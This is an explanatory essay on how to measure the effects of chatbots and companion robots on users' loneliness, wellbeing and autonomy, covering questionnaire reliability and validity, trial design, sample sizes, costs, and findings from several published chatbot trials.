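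These percentages show that the combination occurs, but they are weak evidence about its cause. The analysis was exploratory, and imprecise scores will put some people on the wrong side of a midpoint by chance. Blackboard's percentage matched Facebook's, even though few students find Blackboard hard to stop using. Blackboard could frustrate autonomy in a different way, because students usually have to use the platform their university chose.

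### One word for several constructs

METUX is one of many ways to divide up autonomy. In their review of 161 papers, Bennett and colleagues observe that METUX gives no clear basis for its choice of spheres. Of the papers that did not explicitly define autonomy or agency, 47 implied a meaning, but some of the others contradicted themselves. One, about a two-player game, tied agency to making decisions rather than carrying out orders. It later reported that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency, by which they meant doing some of the shooting.

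Bennett and colleagues sort the meanings of autonomy along four lines: whether it concerns causing things or being true to oneself, whether it is a feeling or a fact about someone's situation, how long it lasts, and whether it means independence from others or acting with their support. Eighty papers dealt only with people's actual situation, 46 only with their experience, and 33 with both. Seventy-two covered only episodes shorter than a day, while 35 covered only longer stretches of life. A true result about these short episodes could therefore be irrelevant to someone deciding whether to have a robot in her home.

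Three recent questionnaires differ in the same way, so pooling their "autonomy scores" would mean averaging different things. *SHRIMP* (2026), about a system for refining robots' plans, has five items, including "The system let me do things my own way." *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), about writing with AI, averages three items, including one on control over the content and another on whether the result matched the writer's intention. A client delighted with a ghostwritten speech would probably agree with the second and not the first. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, planned questions for older adults on directing the conversation, changing the settings, getting support for health goals, and being comfortable with the wider social effects.

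### Watching what users do

All these questionnaires record people's sense of autonomy, so an evaluator also needs behavioural measures of what they do. For example, a retired man might ask a chatbot to help him choose an electricity tariff.

An evaluator can check whether a user understands a chatbot's advice by asking them, before they act on it, to explain what the chatbot recommended, what it would cost and when it would be a bad choice. The evaluator then scores the explanation against the facts. The transparency questionnaire in *SHRIMP* asks whether users feel well informed, which doesn't test their understanding because people can be confident and wrong.

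The evaluator can also record whether the user looks at another tariff, or can name one, before deciding. This needs a follow-up question, because the user might have compared all the tariffs earlier.

Whether he declines or revises suggestions is harder to interpret, since someone who gets good advice has little reason to refuse it. An evaluator can give him a practice task with no real money and plant some suggestions that conflict with what he has said he wants. Suppose he accepts 90% of the suitable suggestions and 80% of the unsuitable ones, while another user accepts 90% and 20%. If 95% of the chatbot's suggestions in ordinary use were suitable, their overall acceptance rates would be about 90% and 87%, so the logs would show little difference between them. The practice task would show that only the second user rejects most unsuitable suggestions. For revisions, the evaluator should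 count changes of substance, such as a shorter contract, and ignore corrected spelling.

Finally, the evaluator can test whether the user can still do the task without the chatbot. This means giving the user similar tasks before and after the trial and comparing any change in performance with that of people who never had the chatbot. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), an experiment with physics students, used marks from the school's regular exams as its before and after measures. An advantage of such exams is that nobody designed them to make the technology look good.

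Losing a skill does not always mean losing autonomy. The man may have hated comparing tariffs and been glad to stop. But Bennett and colleagues found papers in which people in supported living valued doing things for themselves, and for them, having a say in the decision was not enough. The simplest remedy is to ask people at the start which skills they want to keep.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that a reviewer may be unable to detect a gradual shift in someone's reliance on an assistant from any single reply. They also warn that an average can hide a group that is doing badly, while careless searching through subgroups can produce false alarms. An evaluator would therefore need to repeat the measures over months and decide in advance which groups to examine.

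### Reliability

A reliable measure gives consistent results. For a questionnaire with several items, the usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far the answers rise and fall together:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four people answer three questions about loneliness, each on a scale from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often").

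| Person | Lacks companionship | Feels left out | Feels isolated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cora | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 |

The item variances add up to 2, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.9. Researchers often treat 0.7 as acceptable. If the last question had instead asked how often people feel close to others, and the evaluator had forgotten to reverse the scores, the last column would be 3, 3, 2, 2. The totals would then be 5, 7, 7 and 9, with a variance of 2, and α would fall to zero.

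The 2018 METUX questionnaires had alphas from 0.66 to 0.88. In the larger 2023 study, every alpha was above 0.75. The loneliness questions in *Self-Expansion Through AI* reached 0.94 on omega, a related statistic.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing, or the right thing. The six-question average in *Living with AI Companions* had an alpha of 0.88 although its questions came from six constructs. A very high alpha can be a sign of bad data. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, the four parts of an autonomy questionnaire had alphas between 0.991 and 0.999 in a pilot with 500 students, then between 0.72 and 0.90 in the experiment. The pilot values mean that students gave almost the same answer to every question within each part, possibly because they were not reading carefully.

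Alpha also doesn't measure whether a score is stable from week to week. Warwick-Edinburgh scale scores taken a week apart correlated at 0.83, according to *Fear, xenophobia and collectivism as predictors of well-being during Coronavirus disease 2019*, a study from India that summarises earlier tests of the scale.

### Validity

Construct validity is how well a metric measures the construct it is named after. A metric can be reliable but wrong, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy. Researchers can't look up a person's true loneliness, so they have to use indirect evidence to argue that a loneliness metric is valid. Wallach and colleagues describe seven "lenses" for doing this.

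A measure has face validity if it looks reasonable, and content validity if it covers the important parts of the construct and nothing else. It has convergent validity if it agrees with accepted measures of the same or similar things. The Warwick-Edinburgh scale, for example, correlates at 0.77 with the World Health Organization's five-question wellbeing index. A measure has discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of different things. The TENS results are less clear here, because a correlation of 0.76 with usability could mean that "competence at the interface" largely measures usability.

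Hypothesis validity means that the scores match what researchers already know about the construct. For example, social media apps scored higher for relatedness than learning platforms. Predictive validity means that the scores predict related things outside the measure. For loneliness, researchers might check whether people with high scores are more likely to join a befriending scheme. Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If participants learn that a low wellbeing score leads to a worried phone call, some may start to report higher scores.

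Wallach and colleagues also answer several objections to their view that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Some engineers say they already check their tests against labelled examples, but Wallach and colleagues reply that this covers only one narrow kind of validity. They answer the objection that software evaluation isn't social science by arguing that these systems now do subjective, human tasks for very many people. They tell those who say they have no time or budget for social scientists that anyone can use the framework, though consulting experts is probably wise when the stakes are high.

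Their case is very strong for effects on users, since loneliness is the same construct whether a chatbot or a bereavement changed it. It is more debatable for narrow skills where a program can check the answer, although they note that people also disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. They do not recommend simply borrowing social science questionnaires, which is sensible because even the most popular ones have unsolved problems.

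### Comparing groups

One of these problems is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. Researchers test for this with measurement invariance. At the weakest level, the items form the same pattern in each group. At the next level, each item is also tied to the construct equally closely across groups. Scalar invariance further requires that equally satisfied people give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Most researchers would not compare group averages without at least partial scalar invariance.

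Swami and colleagues describe a review of the Satisfaction With Life Scale in which 10 of 11 eligible cross-national studies did not reach scalar invariance. Larger studies had more success. One with managers from 26 nations found partial scalar invariance after relaxing the requirement for three of the five items, and one with adolescents found it in nine of 24 nations. Differences in how people interpret the items may be one reason. In interviews about what the items meant, Germans thought more about basic needs, such as having somewhere to live, while Chinese participants thought more about good living conditions, such as a high income.

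The scale can work much better within one country. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (Joshanloo, 2022) tested it on 5,369 people in the Netherlands and found full scalar invariance across gender, age and education. This problem therefore poses little risk at the outset of a trial that randomly assigns people within one country to a robot or a comparison group, but much more when comparing robot owners in Japan and New York.

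### The smallest change that matters

With enough participants, a trial can detect a change too small for anyone to care about, so evaluators need a threshold for a meaningful change. For the Warwick-Edinburgh scale, both *Bikeability cycle training* and the plan for the brain injury trial use 3 points. A person can gain 3 points by moving up one step on three of the fourteen statements, for example by feeling relaxed, useful and optimistic a little more often. Whether that gain is worth the price of a robot is a separate judgement. One way to set such a threshold is to ask people whether they have noticed an improvement, then measure how much scores changed among those who noticed a small one.

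A change that matters for a group can still be invisible in an individual. Suppose scores on the scale have a standard deviation of 9 points, a measure of how widely people differ. With a week-to-week correlation of 0.83, the typical error in one score is 9 × √(1 − 0.83), or about 3.7 points. The error in the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, about 5.2. One woman's score would have to change by about 10 points before an evaluator could be fairly sure that the change was more than noise. Averaged over 200 people, the same error shrinks to about 0.4 points, so a 3-point average change would stand out clearly. (Some of the week-to-week variation is real, so these figures slightly overstate the error.)

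*Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)* (Maheswaran, Weich and colleagues, 2012) analysed twelve intervention studies and examined separately whether the scale detects change in groups and in individuals. Researchers often report differences between groups as an effect size, d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here, a difference of 3 points on the WEMWBS would be d = 0.33.

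### Lowered expectations and polite answers

Sen's worry about lowered expectations applies to trials too, because the technology being tested could lower what users expect. Suppose a companion robot gives a widow enough company that she stops hoping her son will visit, and he stops visiting. Her loneliness score might still improve, because she now wants less from other people. Random assignment would not remove this effect, since the robot would have caused it, but the evaluator could detect it by counting visits and outings and asking how much company she would like, as well as how she feels.

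People may also give the answers they think the researchers want. The study from India reports that this tendency affects the Warwick-Edinburgh scale no more than similar scales, but that doesn't show the effect is small. In most trials of a robot or chatbot, participants know whether they have the product. Gratitude for receiving it or disappointment at not receiving it may change their answers, so the groups' scores can differ even if the product had no effect. Questions that name the product seem especially prone to this bias. It helps if someone unconnected with the company asks the questions, rather than the robot.

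Behavioural measures can also be biased. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently from people using it for their own purposes.

### Can software infer the scores from text?

Questionnaires take effort to fill in, and chatbot companies already hold much of what their users write. Mitchell and colleagues describe growing interest in having a model estimate someone's score from their language. They consider these estimates a useful starting point for studying long-term effects, but only weak approximations that depend on the setting.

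*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models could use adolescents' private Instagram messages to predict their answers to eight questionnaires. The 80 participants, who had a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, donated about 2.4 million messages. The models' predictions were based on messages from the 30 days that the questionnaires covered.

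The models' predictions were better when the questionnaire asked about something visible in a chat. With the best method of finding relevant messages, predictions correlated with the adolescents' own scores at 0.38 for how often they communicated about mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. The correlation was 0.05 for belonging and −0.22 for social support, which means the models had a slight tendency to predict less support for adolescents who reported more. The models often counted comforting messages as evidence of support, but a friend can offer support without the recipient feeling supported.

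Some failed predictions looked accurate. Predictions of how much people compare themselves with others were 83% accurate, measured by closeness to the true score, but their correlation with the true scores was −0.14. The models had bunched their guesses near the middle. Guessing the average for everyone would also be close most of the time, but it wouldn't show who needs help or who has changed.

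Ding and colleagues used only models they could run on their own secure system, to protect the messages. Stronger models might find and weigh the evidence better. But no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the messages, whereas researchers can ask about it in a questionnaire.

Other studies had more encouraging results for distress than for subtler states. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) found robust correlations with depression and anxiety questionnaires when people chose or wrote single words or short phrases to describe themselves, and weaker correlations when they wrote longer free text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found more emotional cues in the conversations of people who reported more loneliness, but no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use.

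Inferred scores are even riskier when a study uses them to measure its outcome, because a technology can change what people write without changing how they feel. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) trained software on posts from a Reddit forum about loneliness, used it to estimate the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, and treated a lower share as better wellbeing. But someone who starts confiding in a chatbot may stop posting about loneliness on Reddit while feeling as lonely as before. To rule this out, researchers would need to give at least some of the same people a loneliness questionnaire before and after they start using the chatbot.

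## How is a trial with real users designed, and what does it cost?

A loneliness score can fall for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, such as a new neighbour or the end of winter. A randomised controlled trial accounts for this because such changes should affect people with and without the chatbot about equally.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why tests of single replies can't replace such a trial. A test can find manipulative language in a reply without showing that the language influenced anyone.

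### The question and the outcome

A trial needs a more specific question than whether a robot "improves wellbeing". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, includes a template for stating a result: who took part, what the researchers offered them, how much the outcome changed, compared with what, and over what period. A team can fill in most of this before the trial starts. For a companion robot, the claim might be that offering the robot to people over 75 who live alone reduced their loneliness by a certain number of points after six months, compared with offering them a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

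It also helps to write down how the product is supposed to work. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracing a path from a property of the system, through its behaviour, to an effect on a person. A robot might mention a niece's birthday, the user might ring the niece, and regular calls might make the user less lonely. If loneliness doesn't change, a record of the calls would help show which step failed. The path can also include effects on other people, since Ibrahim and colleagues count harms that users unintentionally cause to others. The team might therefore ask the niece how she thinks the relationship has changed.

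The team then picks one primary outcome and preregisters its plan by publishing a dated version before collecting data. If a product has no effect, a team that tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Preregistration lets readers see which outcome the team chose in advance, though the team can still look at the other nineteen.

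### What the comparison group gets

The measured effect of a technology depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose loneliness falls by 2 points among people with a new companion robot, 1.6 among people with last year's version, 1.2 among people whose robot discusses only neutral subjects such as the weather, and 0.4 among people with no robot. A report could correctly give the new robot's effect as 0.4 points compared with the old version, 0.8 compared with neutral conversation, or 1.6 compared with no robot.

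An official deciding whether to pay for robots needs a comparison with no robot or with human visits, while a company deciding whether to release an update needs a comparison with the old version. Comparing the product with the neutral robot helps to explain why it works. Both groups get a device, some attention and something to do in the evening, so a difference between them probably comes from what the robot talks about. People given a neutral robot are also less likely to feel they have missed out.

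The choice of comparison also affects the cost, because smaller effects need many more participants to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, report typical effects of d = 0.7 to 1.0 when researchers compare teaching with no teaching, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active forms of teaching. The figures may not apply to robots, but the pattern probably does.

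People assigned to a comparison group without the chatbot may find a similar one themselves. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of studies measuring how AI affects people's performance. They found that the spread of AI tools makes it hard to define a comparison group and to keep its members from using similar products. If 80% of the chatbot group use the chatbot and 30% of the comparison group use an equivalent, use differs by only 50 percentage points. An effect of d = 0.30 among users would then appear as a difference of roughly 0.15 between the groups.

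### Assigning people and keeping them

Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers record each person's age, previous use of AI and starting score on the primary outcome. They can then divide participants into blocks of similar people, such as regular chatbot users and everyone else, and randomly assign people within each block. The person enrolling participants should not be able to predict the next assignment. Otherwise, they might steer the loneliest applicants towards the robot out of kindness.

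The trial has to last long enough for effects to appear and for the novelty to wear off. The controlled chatbot studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks. They point out that someone who mentions mental health problems ten times in one conversation may just be curious, but ten mentions over ten weekly conversations could indicate higher risk. Some harms may appear only after people lose the product, which is a reason to contact participants again a few months after the trial ends.

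People drop out of long trials, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people receive a robot. Seventy like it and become 1 point less lonely, while thirty find it irritating, become 1 point lonelier and send it back. The average improvement is 0.4 points, but a team that counts only the seventy will report 1 point. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this error by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the product. The team therefore has to persuade people who have sent their robots back to keep answering its questions.

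### Ethics review

An ethics board reviews the plan before recruitment begins. It considers whether people will understand what they are agreeing to, what could go wrong and who will see their data. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the difficulty of studying harmful interactions without exposing people to the harm. The team can partly address this by deciding in advance what would make them step in or stop the trial, such as a sharp fall in someone's wellbeing score.

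Some participants in a companion robot trial will have grown fond of the robot by the time the team collects it. The team should decide beforehand whether participants can keep it, and tell them. The 2026 guidelines also suggest offering the AI system to the comparison group after the study. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues favour dynamic consent, in which researchers revisit consent as the study goes on. This seems especially important when a participant's memory is getting worse, or when she has started telling the robot things she never expected to.

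### What interviews, diaries and short questions add

Researchers need experiential evaluation, rather than a loneliness scale, to explain why thirty people sent their robots back. This kind of evaluation gathers evidence about how using a system feels and what it means to the user.

Repeated short questions capture feelings close to the time they occur. A woman might answer questions on her phone several times a day about how lonely she is, from 0 to 10, and whether anyone is with her. Her morning score might fall from 4 to 2 because the robot greets her at breakfast, while her evening score rises from 4 to 6 because she has stopped going to her bridge club. Her average would stay at 4, and a questionnaire every three months could easily miss both changes.

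Diaries let people record things nobody thought to ask about. One user might write that she turns the robot to face the wall when her sister visits, which could suggest embarrassment or a worry about privacy. An interviewer can then ask her which it is. Naqvi and colleagues give 9 to 20 interviews as typical for a fairly uniform group, so a large trial need not interview everyone. The people interviewed should include some who got worse and some who quit.

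*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts more weight on this kind of evidence than most trial guidance does. It argues that researchers should observe participants directly and try to understand how different people work with AI. It also argues that no objective method gives the best study size, though a large study is preferable to a small one, all else being equal. That balance seems right, because a dozen good interviews can reveal an unexpected effect but can't show how common it is, and people are often wrong about what has changed their mood. Frequent questions about loneliness might make people feel lonelier, so both groups should get the same questions.

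### How many people does a trial need?

The answer depends mainly on the smallest effect the team wants to detect. For two equal groups, the formula in *Statistical primer* can be written in terms of effect size:

n per group = 2 × (z for significance + z for power)² ÷ d²

The significance level is the risk of finding an effect when there is none. Power is the chance of detecting a true effect of size d. The z-values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.960 for a two-sided significance level of 5% and 1.282 for 90% power.

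With n people in each group, chance makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. A difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.960 times that amount. For the trial to pass this threshold nine times out of ten, the true effect, d, has to exceed the threshold by another 1.282 times that amount. So d = 3.242 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the sample-size formula.

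Detecting an effect of d = 0.30 therefore requires about 234 people per group. Detecting an effect one-third that size, d = 0.10, requires about 2,100, or nine times as many. If chatbot use in the comparison group reduces the effect from 0.30 to 0.15, the trial needs about 934 people per group instead of 234.

*A study of target effect sizes in randomised controlled trials* rearranges the same formula to find the smallest effect a given sample can detect. The studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55, a trial has 90% power only for effects of about d = 0.62 or more. An effect that large may be plausible when AI helps people with a task. On the Warwick-Edinburgh wellbeing scale, however, it would be more than 5 points, well above the 3 points some studies treat as meaningful.

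Adjusting for starting scores makes the estimate more precise, so the trial needs fewer people. If scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.6, the team needs about 36% fewer, or 150 per group instead of 234. The 2026 guidelines recommend a 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about AI's effects, which, without that adjustment, raises the number per group from 234 to about 372. The stricter threshold is a sensible safeguard against false positives, but a team with a fixed budget might learn more from longer follow-up. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

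Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning a trial around the smallest difference that would matter. They advise against relying on the effect found in a single published study, because small studies tend to be published when chance has exaggerated their effects.

### Google DeepMind's personalisation trial

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which most of these choices were explicit. The trial tested whether a chatbot's access to personal information about its users changes how close they feel to it, how much they tell it and how they treat its advice.

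The team recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants completed a long survey about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The team then randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. The memory chatbot received a running summary of the participant's earlier conversations. The survey chatbot received a profile that another AI model had written from the participant's survey answers. On five consecutive days, participants talked to their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have, and then answered questions.

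In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the team changed the chatbot's instructions before the main trial.

The team aimed for 380 people per group, enough for at least 90% power to detect d = 0.30. This is more than the 234 needed for a single outcome because the team planned to test several. The first survey was completed by 1,381 people, of whom 1,107 finished the first session and 999 finished all five. Seven of the 999 failed both attention checks, leaving 992. Just under 10% dropped out after the first session, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups. The main analysis included only people who finished, so it was not an intention-to-treat analysis, but with so few dropouts this probably made little difference.

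| Preregistered outcome | How the team measured it | Difference from the control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | A choice of seven pictures showing "self" and "other" | None detected |
| Over-reliance | Impossible AI suggestions that people copied into a list | None detected |
| Self-disclosure | Ratings of how intimate the conversations were and what people had shared | None detected |
| Comfort with asking for advice | Ratings for a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert | Survey group more comfortable asking experts (d = 0.29) |
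| Regret | Ratings of the decision to share information | None detected |

The over-reliance test measured behaviour. Participants listed up to twenty uses for a paperclip and believed they would earn more for valid ones. An assistant offered twenty suggestions, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People with personalised chatbots did not copy significantly more of the impossible ones.

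The trial detected no effect, but it could have missed a small one. The survey group averaged 0.06 points higher than the control group on the seven-point closeness scale. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.3 points, which makes a large difference unlikely.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were less inclined to treat the survey chatbot as a substitute for human advisers because it seemed more like a machine. This is possible, but the result about experts came from a combined analysis that replaced the separate ones in the preregistered plan. Although the paper discloses and explains the change, the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

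The exploratory results show why it helps to record behaviour as well as opinions. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with the memory chatbot than with the control, although the two groups rated their conversations as similarly intimate. People may have told the memory chatbot more without noticing. The average difference over the week was small (3.34 details against 3.04) and fell just short of statistical significance.

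After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a chatbot to seem to know them so soon. This can't easily explain the result for the memory chatbot, which had no memories on the first day. A more convincing explanation, given in a footnote, is that the personalised chatbots had different instructions from the control. In the versions printed in the paper, for example, only the personalised chatbots are told to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising. The control therefore differed from the other chatbots in more than personalisation.

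Some of the clearest changes happened in all three groups. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and by the end they were more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI. In the control and memory groups, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes mainly to repeated exposure to the chatbot. But everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of exposure from that of thinking about relationships every day or answering the same questions five times. A fourth group that wrote about the same topics in a diary instead would have helped separate these effects.

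The trial also had no later follow-up, so nobody knows whether the lower comfort with human advice lasted. Its outcomes did not include loneliness or life satisfaction. The trial gives good evidence about one design feature over five days, which is what the team set out to study, but very little about whether the chatbot was good for people.

An internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, approved the trial. After the trial, the team told participants which chatbot they had used and let them ask for their data to be deleted. Everyone received the full $4 bonus, regardless of what they had written about paperclips.

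### What the participants cost

The paper gives no total budget, but its pay rates and session lengths allow a rough estimate of what participants earned. The first survey took a median of 26 minutes, and the daily sessions averaged 26 minutes. Six sittings come to 2.6 hours, or $52 at $20 an hour. With the $4 bonus, each person earned about $56, so the 992 people in the analysis earned about $56,000 in total.

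This leaves out Prolific's fees, the pilot, computing, staff, and pay for people who completed only part of the study. If the team paid for every completed sitting, including those of people who never came back, the pay would total $60,000 to $63,000.

Detecting d = 0.10 with the same design would take nine times the planned sample, or 10,260 people, and about $575,000 in pay. A simpler trial with two groups and one primary outcome would be cheaper:

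| Smallest effect to detect | People in two groups | Pay at $56 each |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.30 | 468 | $26,000 |
| d = 0.20 | about 1,050 | $59,000 |
| d = 0.10 | about 4,200 | $235,000 |

An effect of 0.10 may be worth the money to detect, because a small average change can come from large losses among a few users. On the Warwick-Edinburgh scale, with a standard deviation of 9, an effect of 0.10 is 0.9 points. The average would fall by that much if 5% of users lost 18 points each and nobody else changed. For a chatbot with millions of users, that would be a serious harm. Finding such a group could take an even larger sample.

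### Robots, and trials that last a year

With a physical robot, participant pay becomes a small part of the budget. Suppose a team wants 234 people in each of two groups to finish a year-long trial and expects a quarter to drop out. It has to recruit 312 per group, or 624 in all. The prices here are illustrative. If each robot costs $1,500 to supply, install and support, robots for one group cost $468,000. Four research visits to each of the 624 homes, at $150 a visit, add about $374,000. Paying each participant $20 per visit adds about $50,000, which is less than 6% of the total of roughly $890,000. That total excludes the salaries of the people who design and analyse the trial.

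A waiting list can reduce the cost because the team can reuse the robots. Half the participants, chosen at random, get a robot first, and the others get one when the first group has finished, so nobody misses out. But the trial can compare the two groups only until the second group gets its robots. People on the list might also put off looking for other company because they know a robot is coming.

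In a care home, residents may talk to each other's robots, so it makes more sense to assign whole homes than individuals. Residents of the same home tend to have similar scores, because they share staff, food and activities, so each extra resident provides less new information. Naqvi and colleagues give the correction:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people in each home, and ICC (the intracluster correlation) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between homes. With 20 residents per home and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each group needs about 456 people instead of 234, or 23 homes. Recruiting more homes helps more than recruiting more residents from the same homes, but it is usually harder.

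Installation can also bias the result. A technician who spends two hours setting up a robot and returns to fix it is company for someone who lives alone. The comparison group should get a similar number of visits, or researchers may mistake the benefit of talking to the technician for an effect of the robot.

Over a year, the product is likely to change. Paskov and colleagues list versioned snapshots (fixed copies of a model) as one solution. This keeps the product the same throughout the trial, but by the end the result may describe a product that nobody can buy. Researchers can instead let the robots update as they would for ordinary customers and record the dates. The trial then measures the effect of the service as people receive it, which may be more useful to a buyer considering a long contract, though it is hard to tell which version was responsible.

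People's goals can also change considerably over months of use, as Mitchell and colleagues note. A woman who wanted company in January might care more about staying steady on her feet after a fall in June. Researchers can ask about each participant's goals at the start and again during the year, while keeping the same primary outcome for everyone. They could also ask the repeated short questions for one week every three months, since few people would answer them daily for a year.

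When participants are in their eighties, some will die or move into a care home before the year is over. The team has to decide beforehand how to count them, because leaving them out could make the robot look better or worse than it is, depending on which group lost more of its frailest members.

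## What have trials with chatbot users found?

Other researchers, unlike the Google DeepMind team, have measured chatbot users' wellbeing over weeks or months. Trials of general chatbots such as ChatGPT have mostly found no lasting gain in wellbeing, while trials of apps built to improve wellbeing have found one.

### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, each chose health, careers or relationships as a subject. The team then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for a single 20-minute conversation. Eight versions gave advice on the chosen subject, one for each combination of three settings: whether the instructions stressed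 safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the chatbot could see the person's survey answers. The ninth, the control, talked about hobbies and interests.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% of them said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobbies group. The hobbies chatbot had no instruction to give advice, but it still made about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. Within the advice groups, giving the chatbot access to survey answers raised the share who followed its advice, by their own report, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were least likely to follow advice on problems they rated as very severe, but even then 62% said they had.

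The 75.6% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because someone already planning to see a physiotherapist could truthfully say they followed advice to see one. The 16-point gap between the groups is better evidence, but it also reflects the kind of advice people got, since trying a new paintbrush and talking to your manager take different amounts of effort and courage.

The team measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobbies group, by 0.09. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage of advice over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny.

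Within the advice groups, people who followed the advice gained more wellbeing than people who ignored it. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, so the difference doesn't prove that the advice works, though a company could easily present it that way. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be both more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better anyway.

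They also checked whether the averages hid people who got worse. On short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, roughly 6% to 8% of people in each condition deteriorated noticeably or crossed the threshold for likely illness. The rates were much the same in the hobbies group, so the advice is unlikely to be the cause, though it could have looked harmful without that comparison.

The trial tested a single conversation, with a product somewhat safer than the public one because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial did not test whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

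### Heavier use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

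*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although its first version, from March 2025, reported several. In that version, for example, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, once the analysis adjusted for how long they used it. The revised version still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

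The adjustment for time was a weak point in the first analysis, because the format changed how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the expressive-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Matching people by time across the groups therefore compares different sorts of people, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

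The finding about heavier use has a bigger problem because nobody assigned people to use the chatbot more. Heavy use might make people lonelier, lonely people might use the chatbot more often, or something else, such as losing a job, might cause both. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the first version, think distress more likely led to use than the reverse. They point out that participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

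Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. Ophir and colleagues object that this isn't enough and give the example of Jonny, a heavy user whose loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. He has improved a lot but is still lonelier than most people. The example doesn't support their objection, because the adjustment compares Jonny with others who started at 32. On the trial's figures, they would typically finish at about 30, so Jonny's 22 would count in favour of heavy use.

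A better objection is that a starting score doesn't account for later events. A woman whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier by the fourth, and the analysis would link her chatbot use to her loneliness even if her partner's departure caused both. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by randomly giving some people a daily limit, as Ophir and colleagues recommend.

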